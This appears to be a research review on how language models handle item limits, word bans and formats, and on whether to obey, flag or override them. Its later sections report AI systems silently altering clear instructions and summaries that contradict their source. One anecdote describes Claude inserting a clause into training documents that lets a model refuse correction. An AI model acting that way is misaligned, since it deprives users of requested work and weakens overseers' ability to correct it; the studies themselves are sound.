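*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purely mathematical example. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar requires a string that starts with 0 to continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Under a mask, half of all outputs are 00000, because half of them start with 0 and can only continue with zeros.

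The size of the distortion depends on how much probability the model had given to allowed tokens. Write α₁, α₂, … for the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking changes the probability of a valid answer from P(y) to

P(y) / (α₁ · α₂ · α₃ · …).

For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the string's probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, every α is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. The distortion can become large when the model repeatedly puts most of its probability on tokens the mask forbids. It therefore makes sense to state a constraint in the prompt even when the decoder enforces it, because if the model follows the instruction, more of its probability is already on allowed tokens.

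The format of catalogue titles may matter for similar reasons. When Goksu and colleagues changed titles such as "Matrix, The" to "The Matrix", 18.4% of the catalogue began with the same token. In the original format, no opening token was shared by more than 1.8% of titles. The hit rate was 12.47% with the original format and 10.67% with the changed one. They suggest the shape of the prefix tree as a possible reason, but the change also altered the model's training text.

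Grammar-aligned decoding tries to remove the distortion. *AdapTrack* (2025) formulates the aim as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid answers the same as in the unrestricted model. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the chance that an answer continuing from that token will be valid. In the restaurant example, that chance is 0.01/0.60 for "Lu" and 1 for Marco's, so the products are 0.01 and 0.40, which are the correct proportions.

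Calculating these chances exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical, so researchers approximate them. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a method by Park and colleagues approaches the correct distribution in the long run, and one by Gonzalez and colleagues reaches it by repeatedly revising valid beginnings. Rejecting whole answers until one complies also preserves the proportions, but can take a lot of computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion to reduce computation, and reports results comparable to those of undistorted methods on its tasks. *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask on and rewards complete answers, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to poor endings.

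Alignment corrects only the error that the mask introduced. If a ban on "Paris" leaves only wrong one-word answers, an aligned decoder will still give a wrong answer, choosing each one in proportion to the probability the model originally gave it.

### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering also intervenes while the model is writing, but it changes the internal state from which the model computes its probabilities. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, applied it to constraints of the kind found in IFEval. They ran pairs of prompts, identical except that one included an instruction, and averaged the difference between the two internal states at the end of the prompt. If u is that average difference scaled to length 1, and h is the state at one layer, steering replaces h with

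h + c · u,

where the weight c sets the strength. They tested four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2.

For length, they derived a steering vector from general requests to be brief, because deriving a separate vector for every possible limit seemed impractical. In one example, Phi-3's plot for a film shrank from 324 words to 203, 81 and 23 as the steering strength c rose from 0 to 10, 20 and 40. They then gave the model 200 requests with limits of one to five sentences, and steering with c = 20 improved compliance at every limit. The vector makes answers shorter but doesn't represent the particular limit, so a strength that works for five sentences may be wrong for fifteen.

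To exclude words, Stolfo and colleagues first built steering vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear", but adding one made the banned word more likely. They then built a vector from requests to include the word and subtracted it, which significantly reduced how often the word appeared. In one case, a model told not to use "step" wrote "By following these steps", but with steering it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

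The failed vectors suggest that banning a word makes it more prominent inside the model, as the priming explanation predicts. They do not show that the full instruction backfires, because the vector contains only an average difference from the end of the prompt, while a model reading the real instruction can also use the word "not" as it writes.

Steering can't guarantee compliance, because every token keeps some probability. It also lowered answer quality slightly in most comparisons, and in a few cases the models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such damage to methods that apply the same settings throughout an answer, and calls the problem oversteering. Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, which people using a commercial model through its interface normally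 don't have.

### Checking the finished answer

Checks on the finished text work with any model. The simplest repair is truncation, which cuts the list after the Nth item. This guarantees that the list stays within the limit but may discard the best items. Suppose a model lists seven restaurants by distance, with ratings of 3.9, 4.1, 4.0, 4.3, 3.8, 4.8 and 4.7. Truncating the list to five removes the two highest-rated places and leaves an average of 4.02, while the best five average 4.38. Asking the model to list the best first avoids this if it ranks them well. Truncation can also leave an introduction that mentions seven restaurants above a list of five. A decoder that forces the list to end at five has the same weakness if the prompt didn't include the limit.

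A filter deletes items that break an exclusion, so it can leave the list too short. If Luigi's is excluded and is third in a list of seven restaurants, cutting the list to five and then filtering leaves four, whereas filtering first leaves six to choose from. A developer who needs exactly five should ask for a few extra, filter the list, and then cut it to five. Deleting a name from running prose is harder, because the sentence around it may no longer make sense. The model can rewrite the passage, but the software then has to check the new version.

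When a simple repair can't fix an answer, the software can discard it and sample another. Vasileva found that 5.7% of answers met all eight constraints they were given. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would meet them all would be about 25%.

Real gains are smaller, as Vasileva's experiments with retries confirmed, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 57% of the time on one request in ten and never on the others. Its average is still 5.7%, but five attempts per request raise it only to about 10%. When every attempt fails, the software has to return an answer that breaks a constraint or report that it found no valid answer.

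What resampling can guarantee also depends on the verifier. A program that counts list items can guarantee that no accepted answer exceeds the limit, but a model judge can't guarantee that every accepted answer follows "no seafood". Suppose 20% of answers break that exclusion, and the judge accepts every compliant answer but misses half of the violations. Then 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, of accepted answers would include seafood. Allowing more attempts wouldn't lower this rate, because the software stops at the first answer the judge accepts.

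The table sets out what each method guarantees if the software works correctly and the model finishes its answer:

| Method | Counts | Words | Meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on single tokens | Nothing | Only the masked tokens are absent | Nothing |
| Full-strength word ban with backtracking | Nothing | Every form that the check recognises is absent | Nothing; paraphrases remain possible |
| Grammar with an item counter | A maximum, minimum or exact number of marked items | Nothing, unless the grammar also excludes the word | Nothing; items may be padding |
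| List of permitted names | Nothing without a counter | No other name in the fields it governs | Only as accurate as the list |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | The same as the grammar it uses | The same as the grammar it uses | Nothing; it corrects probabilities |
| Activation steering | Nothing; answers tend to be shorter | Nothing; the word tends to be rarer | Nothing |
| Truncation | A maximum | Nothing | Nothing |
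| Filtering | Nothing; the list may become too short | Listed words are absent from the items that remain | Only as reliable as the judge |
| Resampling, with failed answers withheld | Any limit a program can check | Any ban a program can check | Only as reliable as the judge |

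## Does obeying a constraint make answers less complete?

Some constraints are meant to remove content from an answer, while others remove it only as a side effect. With an item limit, the loss is intended, because a user who asks for five items has accepted that the rest will be missing. A ban on commas or on a common word should remove nothing, since a writer can state the same facts without it, so any content lost is a side effect.

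### What an item limit has to remove

If R items are relevant and the limit N is smaller than R, an answer can cover at most N/R of them. With twelve relevant items and a limit of five, that is 5/12, or about 42%. A rater who scores comprehensiveness (how fully an answer covers its subject) may mark the answer down for obeying the user.

Coverage also counts every item equally. Suppose five of the twelve items are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the user, and the other seven are worth 1 each, for a total of 37. A list of the best five items provides 30/37, or 81%, of the value, and a list of the worst five provides 14%. Both lists cover 42% of the items, so the quality of a limited answer depends on which items the model chooses.

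Researchers can study that choice by varying the word limit. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) has models summarize the same document at several lengths, on the assumption that a model that summarizes well drops the least important content first. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied this idea to 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater listed the main arguments on both sides of each question. Eight models answered with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words and with no limit, and a model judge recorded which arguments each answer made.

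Every model covered fewer arguments as the word limit tightened. Depending on the model, only 13% to 22% of the arguments appeared in at least half of its answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words, and 26% to 35% never appeared at those lengths. All eight models kept libertarian arguments more consistently than authoritarian ones, and left-wing economic arguments more consistently than right-wing ones, by more than the slight imbalance in the list could explain, though only nine of the questions had an economic side. The researchers did not assess whether the surviving arguments were the stronger ones, and a user who asks for the three main arguments can't see which others the model dropped.

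Some answers lost more than the limits required. Grok 4 averaged 181 words with no limit, so a limit of 200 should have changed little, yet its average fell to 107. With a limit of 1,000 words, by contrast, every model wrote between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much as it did with no limit. Models seem to treat a word limit partly as a hint about the desired length, much as Barali and Paudel found with numbers of items.

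### Trivial bans and shorter answers

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested bans that should not make answers worse. They gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, adding one of eight bans to each request. Six bans each ruled out one thing (commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however"), and two ruled out commas together with either colons or lists. A model judge then rated the comprehensiveness of the answers with and without the ban from 1 to 10, with the two presented side by side in random order.

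With GPT-4o as the judge, these were the average results:

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% also includes ratings by GPT-4o mini, which put Mistral's loss at 14.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the three models it judged in the same order as the GPT judges did.

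Among the single bans, the comma ban did the most damage, cutting Qwen2.5's average rating from 8.97 to 2.60. The list ban did the least, although it changes an answer's layout far more than removing commas does. Qwen2.5's explanation of vaccines shrank from 402 words in seven numbered steps to a single 55-word paragraph when it was told not to use the word "the".

Few users forbid commas, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested four instructions that companies might give a chatbot. One told the model to start with the substance and not open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" Qwen2.5's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 on average and lost 40% of their comprehensiveness, while Llama 3.1 8B's lost 18%. Requiring a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 20% for Qwen2.5 and 13% for Llama. Asking for plain language reduced it even more, but some of that loss was intended, because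 the instruction also told the models to avoid technical terms and complex sentences.

### How much content disappears?

The researchers tested whether shorter answers lose only padding. They had GPT-4o list the factual claims in unrestricted answers to eight of the requests and look for each claim in the restricted answers. On average, the restricted answers contained 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long. If the models had cut only padding, they should have kept a larger share of the claims than of the length.

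However, the figure overstates the loss, because two full answers to the same question rarely make all the same claims. The study did not measure how much two unrestricted answers overlap, but Mistral's results under the ban on lists suggest that the overlap may be well below 100%. Those answers were slightly longer than the unrestricted ones, and GPT-4o rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive, yet they contained just 59% of the original claims. New claims, which the method does not count, had probably replaced the rest. Compared with that 59%, Llama's average of 57% is weak evidence of lost content, while Qwen2.5's 38% is much stronger evidence.

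Ten people with scientific or technical training also compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer had been written under a ban. Their ratings changed as follows:

| Criterion | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key points | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
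| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

People often favour longer answers, which could explain part of these drops. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a preference for length alone would have lowered all the ratings about equally. Instead, they say, coverage, comprehensiveness and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as conciseness and readability. Their comparison leaves out correctness, which fell less than readability for all three models.

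The reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The raters also found the shorter answers less concise, perhaps because their instructions described a short answer that says little as "empty, not concise", or because a poor overall impression lowered every rating. Comprehensiveness, as defined, is close to a measure of length, since the top ratings required examples, nuances and edge cases. Someone who asks for an explanation of gradient descent "in simple terms", as one request did, may not want those. The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that readers lost something.

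The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and five of them have 30 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models did not consistently lose less, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion-parameter one. The study included no current frontier model, so its percentages are a reason to test a ban on the model in use, but they are a poor estimate of the result.

### A failure of planning?

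The researchers ran the same bans on the base versions of three of the models. Comprehensiveness fell by 11% for Mistral and 8% for Llama, and rose by 7% for Qwen2.5. The unrestricted answer won between 45% and 59% of the comparisons, which is close to chance. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning creates the problem by tying a model's knowledge to a few familiar answer templates, which a ban disrupts.

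The comparison supports that conclusion but has two weaknesses. The base models' unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. The base models may also have ignored the bans, and the paper reports compliance only for the tuned models. Instruction tuning may have made Llama and Mistral more fragile, but GPT-4o still rated their tuned versions with the bans slightly higher than their base versions without them.

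To find out whether the models were unable to write a full answer under a ban, the researchers tried writing in two passes. The model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban. The table shows the length kept, averaged over the bans on commas and on "the":

| Model | Ban stated with the question | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
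| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral could evidently write long texts without commas or "the". Qwen2.5 had more trouble, and its rewrites without commas kept only 40% of the length. The researchers describe the short answers as a planning failure, in which the model settles on a minimal answer when it is given the ban, although it could write a fuller one.

The test covered only ten requests and measured length rather than content. The second-pass prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the single-pass prompt lacked. Some of the recovery may come from that instruction. If so, adding it to the original request might work without a second pass, but the study did not try this.

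The other evidence for a planning failure comes from probes that predicted an answer's length before the model began writing, like those that Dong and colleagues used. The researchers report the probes' accuracy as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean length),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always guesses the mean. R² ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3 30B, and tended to be higher for models that lost more comprehensiveness. In the two base models tested it was negative, so the probe did worse than guessing the mean.

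These results don't show that the model had planned a length. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, which a probe can easily detect. If a model wrote about 450 words without a ban and 50 with one, a probe that only recognised the ban would predict length almost perfectly. R² should therefore be higher the more a ban shortens answers, whether or not the model plans. The probes for the base models also had only 30 examples, compared with 120 for the tuned models. The rewriting test is stronger evidence because changing the procedure produced a different result.

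### Why single ratings can miss the loss

When GPT-4o mini compared pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it reported a 23.4% loss. When the same judge rated each answer alone, it reported a loss of only 3.5%. With lists banned, the paired comparison showed a 12.9% loss and the individual ratings showed none. A short answer can be accurate and well written, so a judge that never sees the fuller version may not notice what is missing.

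The tests differed in their criteria as well as in how they presented the answers. The individual ratings averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, so a clear but thin answer could still score well. In the paired test, the judge compared comprehensiveness and had instructions to "be discriminating". Seeing a long answer beside a short one may also exaggerate the contrast. The true loss could lie anywhere between the two figures, or depend on which qualities matter to the user. The paired comparison is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much a ban worsens answers, because it compares each answer with the one the model would have given without the ban.

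### Does formatting make models less accurate?

A constraint may also make an answer wrong. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how harder tasks affect compliance. It also measured how formatting constraints affect accuracy, on tasks that included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the most striking result, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93% to 27%.

The two figures come from different tasks. The 93% is an average over single questions of three kinds, answered without a formatting constraint. The 27% is for requests with three mathematics problems and a constraint. With a constraint, o4-mini scored 85.9% on one problem and 53.7% on five, about twice its score on three. Mittal suggests that the model devoted reasoning to the format that it needed for the mathematics. But Mittal also capped the output at 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning, so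 some answers may have been cut off. A fair test would compare the same three problems with and without the constraint.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers took mathematics, multi-step questions and programming tasks that a model had already solved, and derived five constraints from its own correct answer, such as the number of sentences or the method it had used. They then gave the model the same task with those constraints added. Its first answer already met all of them, so the constraints could not have made the task impossible. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of the tasks, and the other 20 models solved between 64.1% and 88.5%.

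The constraints did not cause all of this drop. When the researchers made mathematics problems longer by rewording them, without adding any constraints, six models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved before. With the constraints, they solved 86.5% to 91.3%. Each model's share was between 3 and 8 percentage points lower with the constraints than with the rewording. Some of the remaining failures were correct solutions that the automatic scoring rejected because of their form, for example a missing unit.

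When the researchers added one constraint at a time, length and keyword constraints did the most harm. Smaller models kept about 77% of their successes with either type, compared with 85% for constraints on the answer's structure. The keyword constraints included both required and forbidden words, so the study doesn't show the effect of exclusions alone. In seven models examined on mathematics, attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. Constraints may distract the models, but a model might also return to the instructions more often when it is already failing to solve the problem.

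### The format tax

Many applications need answers in JSON, and developers also use JSON schemas to enforce item limits through the providers' interfaces. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define this tax as a model's performance with free-form answers minus its performance in a required format. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

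Asking for a particular format in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, even without a decoding rule to enforce it. Adding a grammar that blocked invalid tokens usually lowered accuracy slightly more. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone. Better decoding methods can therefore recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

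Asking for a format mostly did not reduce the accuracy of newer closed models. Without an enforced grammar, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when asked for a format, with the largest gains on logic puzzles. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. This is evidence that training can remove the loss of accuracy, but four closed models are too few to show that closed models in general resist it. Enforcing the format sometimes reduced accuracy too. With an enforced XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of answers.

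Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a required format hurts performance depends on how much capacity the model has to spare. On hard mathematics problems, a long JSON schema with many required fields lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of that loss came from a limit of 2,048 output tokens, which cut off 49% of the answers. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back to 84.0%. With a short schema with only one field for reasoning, Haiku did slightly better than without JSON. These results can be reconciled with those of Lee and colleagues, who found no drop in performance for the same model but used relatively simple schemas.

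GPT-4o mini lost 28 points with the long schema even though none of its answers were cut off. It also lost 31% of its comprehensiveness under the trivial bans, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues present this loss as evidence that closed models are affected too. The model's age seems a better explanation than whether its weights are public.

The results for stronger models are less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON in Fan's main test. In a separate experiment, it first scored 93% with the long schema, then 60% and 63% in later reruns. Fan attributes the change to the provider's service, because the other conditions stayed stable. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Fan also cites a causal analysis in which Yuan and colleagues found no effect of output format in 43 of 48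 scenarios.

Both studies found that it helps to separate the work from the formatting. When Lee and colleagues let open-weight models answer freely and then reformat the answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. When the models instead reasoned before writing the formatted answer, accuracy improved in 43 and worsened in 11. The gain from reformatting resembles the recovery in the test with banned words, and it has the same drawback of requiring a second call to the model. On writing tasks, where LaTeX lowered the quality of the prose, reformatting recovered part of the loss but reasoning first did not.

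### When shorter answers are better

Asking for less can also make answers more accurate. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) told models to answer mathematics problems in fewer than 50 words and reading questions in fewer than 10. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% for four large models but fell by 3.1 points for three small ones. Hakim attributes the gain to a reduction in overelaboration, in which a large model adds unnecessary steps and makes mistakes in them.

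The size of the gain depends heavily on how Hakim chose the problems. The test used 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because small models had beaten large ones on them. Almost any change of prompt may help on problems chosen because the original prompt failed. If brevity made no difference on the other problems, a gain of 26 points on 7.7% of the full set would raise overall accuracy by about two points. If brevity lowered accuracy on the other problems, overall accuracy could fall. Even within the selected set, brevity did not help large models catch up on questions that require combining information from a passage. Asking for the answer alone, without reasoning, lowered accuracy.

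Longer factual answers contain a larger share of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. For descriptions of other subjects, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If a short biography stated 10 facts and a long one 50, the short one would have about 9 correct facts and 0.6 errors on average, and the long one about 45 correct facts and 4.8 errors. The short version suits a reader who can't check the facts, while the long one suits a reader who needs many facts and can check them.

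Brevity can also remove padding. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) measured ROUGE-L precision, the share of an answer's words that match a reference answer in order. Asking for a brief answer raised this score for seven of ten older open models, including Gemma 2 9B, whose score rose from 21.3 to 41.5. Cutting words that aren't in the reference raises the score automatically, so the increase shows that the answers contained less extra text, but not that they kept everything useful.

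Models can learn to be brief without an instruction in the prompt. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a model for images and text that learned from curated data to give shorter answers, while staying competitive with models of similar answer length. The researchers checked whether its answers were shorter because it refused more often, and found that refusals explained at most 1.8% of the difference in length.

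These results measure accuracy, overlap and cost, not reader preference, but they suggest when a limit is likely to help. A short answer suits a reader who needs one fact or a decision, or who would have to search a long reply for the relevant sentence. Someone choosing a restaurant may be better served by five good options than by twelve. Someone checking which medicines interact with a new prescription needs the whole list, and a limit of five could leave out an important one. For a hard problem, a short answer can still work if the model reasons first and the limit applies only to the final reply.

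## When should a model depart from a limit or an exclusion?

Suppose someone who has just started warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, tells a chatbot what else they take and asks, "Which of these interact with it? Three at most." Four of them do: ibuprofen, fluconazole, amiodarone and St John's wort. An answer that names three of them is accurate and within the limit, but the user may conclude that the fourth is safe. A three-item limit on restaurant recommendations doesn't carry this risk, because everyone knows that a city has more than three restaurants.

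An exclusion can also rule out the only correct answer, such as when a user asks for the capital of France but bans the word "Paris". The model can still reply that the answer is the excluded word, unless the user also demands a one-word answer.

Some requests contradict themselves, such as a request for exactly five hotels but no more than three. The model then has to choose a number, ask which one the user meant, or decline.

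### What the developers' rules ask

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritise the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. This ranking settles a conflict between a developer's limit of three hotels and a user's request for five, but not a conflict between two numbers in the same message.

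Under the December 2025 edition of the Model Spec, a model should follow explicit instructions and reasonably address what they imply, without overstepping. When editing a text, for example, it should change only what the user asked it to. It may point out that a request seems to work against the user's goals, but the user decides. By default, it also shouldn't mislead the user by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. In the warfarin case, these rules together favour listing three items and noting that there is a fourth.

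Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), similarly says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. The first example is close to an item limit, but "a word" is loose, and "exactly one word" would leave much less room for interpretation.

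Claude should also share relevant information by default, although other considerations can outweigh this. It may voice concerns about how a user wants something done, but should respect the user's wishes. If it declines part of a task, it should say so and not present a weakened result as its best work. Developers can restrict the topics Claude discusses, but it should still tell users what it can't help with and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A pharmacy's chatbot with a limit of three items would therefore have reason to mention a dangerous fourth interaction.

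Both companies leave much to the model's judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and uses fixed rules for some high-stakes behaviours. Elsewhere it prefers broad principles, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. The same trade-off applies to a user's constraints. A limit of three is easy to test, but the user may not have anticipated a fourth interaction.

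### Obey, flag or override

The case for exact obedience is that the user decides what the answer is for. The person asking about warfarin may have already discussed St John's wort with a pharmacist, or may be filling in a form with three lines, and a model seldom knows this. Obedience also makes a model dependable, which matters most to developers whose software expects a particular number of items. In the warfarin case, however, exact obedience leaves the user with a risk they may not know about.

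A model can instead obey the limit and flag what it left out. If the user asks for three interactions, it lists three and adds, "At least one more of your medicines interacts with warfarin." The user gets the list they asked for and learns enough to decide whether to change the limit. The objection is that flags add text the user didn't ask for. If every list of restaurants ended with a reminder that others exist, users would learn to skip these reminders, including the one about warfarin.

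The best argument for overriding the limit and listing all four is that people set limits to save time, not to remain ignorant of a danger, and a good pharmacist wouldn't stop at three. A user is also much less likely to overlook a fourth entry than a vague warning. But this approach relies on the model's estimate of the harm, and if that estimate is wrong, the model has disobeyed the user without any benefit.

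A rough calculation shows where these positions diverge. Let p be the probability that the omitted item matters, H the harm if the user never learns of it, and m the probability that the user overlooks a flag. Let c be the cost of reading the flag and d the cost of breaking the limit. If an override always prevents the harm, the expected costs are:

- obey without comment: p · H
- obey and flag: c + m · p · H
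- override: d

With invented values of p = 0.2, H = 1,000, m = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 5, the expected loss for the warfarin list is 200 for obeying without comment, 21 for the flag and 5 for the override, so the override is best. If a fourth entry would crash the software that reads the list, d might be 100, and the flag becomes best. For restaurants, H might be 1. Obeying without comment then has an expected loss of 0.2, less than the flag or the override.

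The model has to guess all of these values, and if it overestimates H, overriding will seem right far too often. A bad guess does less damage when the model says it is overriding the limit, because the user then knows to look for the extra item and can delete it. For the warfarin list, the safest reply probably keeps the three entries and names the fourth medicine in a separate sentence. A strict reader would still call this an override, since the reply gives four interactions, but the user can see what the model did and why.

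### Silent overrides at work

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models change an instruction without saying so. Waseem AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells AI models to businesses and so competes with some of the developers whose models the study tested. The study gave 15 models the same 145 workplace prompts from 12 business areas. Each prompt was a clear, lawful instruction, such as to draft negotiated payment terms, write a personnel policy or update an internal API (an interface between programs). A model was supposed to write what the user requested or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. It failed if it silently weakened or altered the instruction.

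| Model | Silent overrides | Share of 145 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models, on average | 6.5 | 4.5% |

The 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%. Counting only completed cases raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable. The gap between Claude and the other models is far too large to be due to chance, although each model apparently answered each prompt only once.

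The absolute rates are less certain, because they depend on judging whether an added clause weakens an instruction or is just competent drafting. That judgment is hardest in fields where documents usually contain protective language, which are also the fields where Claude's rates were highest. The two Claude models overrode 70.8% of legal instructions, compared with 19.9% for the other models. In healthcare operations the figures were 65.4% and 5.9%. Each area had about 12 prompts, so each of these Claude percentages is based on roughly two dozen answers.

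AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of cases Claude said that it had substituted its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. These admissions are weak evidence of why it made the changes, since models often give in to a user who keeps objecting. The overrides conflict with Anthropic's rule against passing off a weakened result as a full one, though Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

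The study tested altered content, not item limits or exclusions, and a model that softens a payment clause won't necessarily list six restaurants when asked for five. But the result is relevant to the case for overriding instructions, which assumes that models can tell when a user needs protection. The instructions in the study were lawful and clear, and two of the most capable models still changed them often.

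An unrequested change can do damage that takes time to trace. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents for training a model to accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude added a line saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The training then failed on this point, though it worked for other unusual beliefs. Lundqvist found the clause only after running the whole experiment. When pressed, Claude acknowledged that it had added the clause and that "it was not your request". This is one anecdote, and the clause may not be the only reason the training failed.

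Models from other companies also make unrequested changes. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), the earlier conversation favoured one decision, and users then asked for a letter or announcement to carry out their own. Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 (36%) contained unrequested changes. DeepSeek almost never refused, but it altered 29 of its 44 texts, nearly always by adding apology, self-blame or conciliatory language. It altered 28 of 29 letters about rehiring someone but only 1 of 15 announcements that a role would close. GPT altered 9 of 45 texts. These rates are much higher than the 5.8% in AlShikh's study, probably because the earlier conversation pulled the models away from the instruction.

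An explicit instruction to stick to the source doesn't always prevent such changes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) presents summaries in which GPT-4o stated the opposite of a document's claim, with no disclaimer, after being told to report only what the document said. In another example, a model's reasoning identified the document as fabricated propaganda, but the summary didn't describe the document faithfully. A reader of either summary couldn't tell that the model disagreed with the source. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

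### When no answer can comply

The Constraint Saturation Evaluation in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* included 444 requests that no text could satisfy. Some contained two constraints that directly contradicted each other, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to use the word "telephone". In 389 of them, there were more than two constraints, which could not all be met together. Models met 28.2% of the individual constraints in these requests.

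The models were fairly consistent about which side of a contradiction they gave up:

| Contradiction | Usually kept | Usually broken |
|---|---|---|
| Include certain words, but avoid a letter in them | The words (73–100%) | The letter ban (0–7%) |
| Include numerals, but use no digits | The digit ban (84–91%) | The numerals (0%) |
| Alternate long and short sentences, but make each longer than the last | Alternation (56%) | Steady growth (7%) |

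When instructions conflict, models drop some exclusions and keep others. They dropped the ban on a letter, which affects almost every word, but kept the ban on digits, which is easy to follow by writing nothing numerical. In the larger sets, Vasileva found that models kept bans on a single word in 90% to 100% of cases and exact word counts in 2% to 7%. If a user unknowingly asks for something impossible, the model will therefore tend to miss the counts first. Nothing suggests that the models weighed which constraint mattered more to the user.

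The checking programs recorded which constraint an answer broke, but not whether the model told the user. Vasileva reports no "hallucinated compliance" on these requests, which means only that no answer passed every check. A model could still break a constraint and present its answer as complete.

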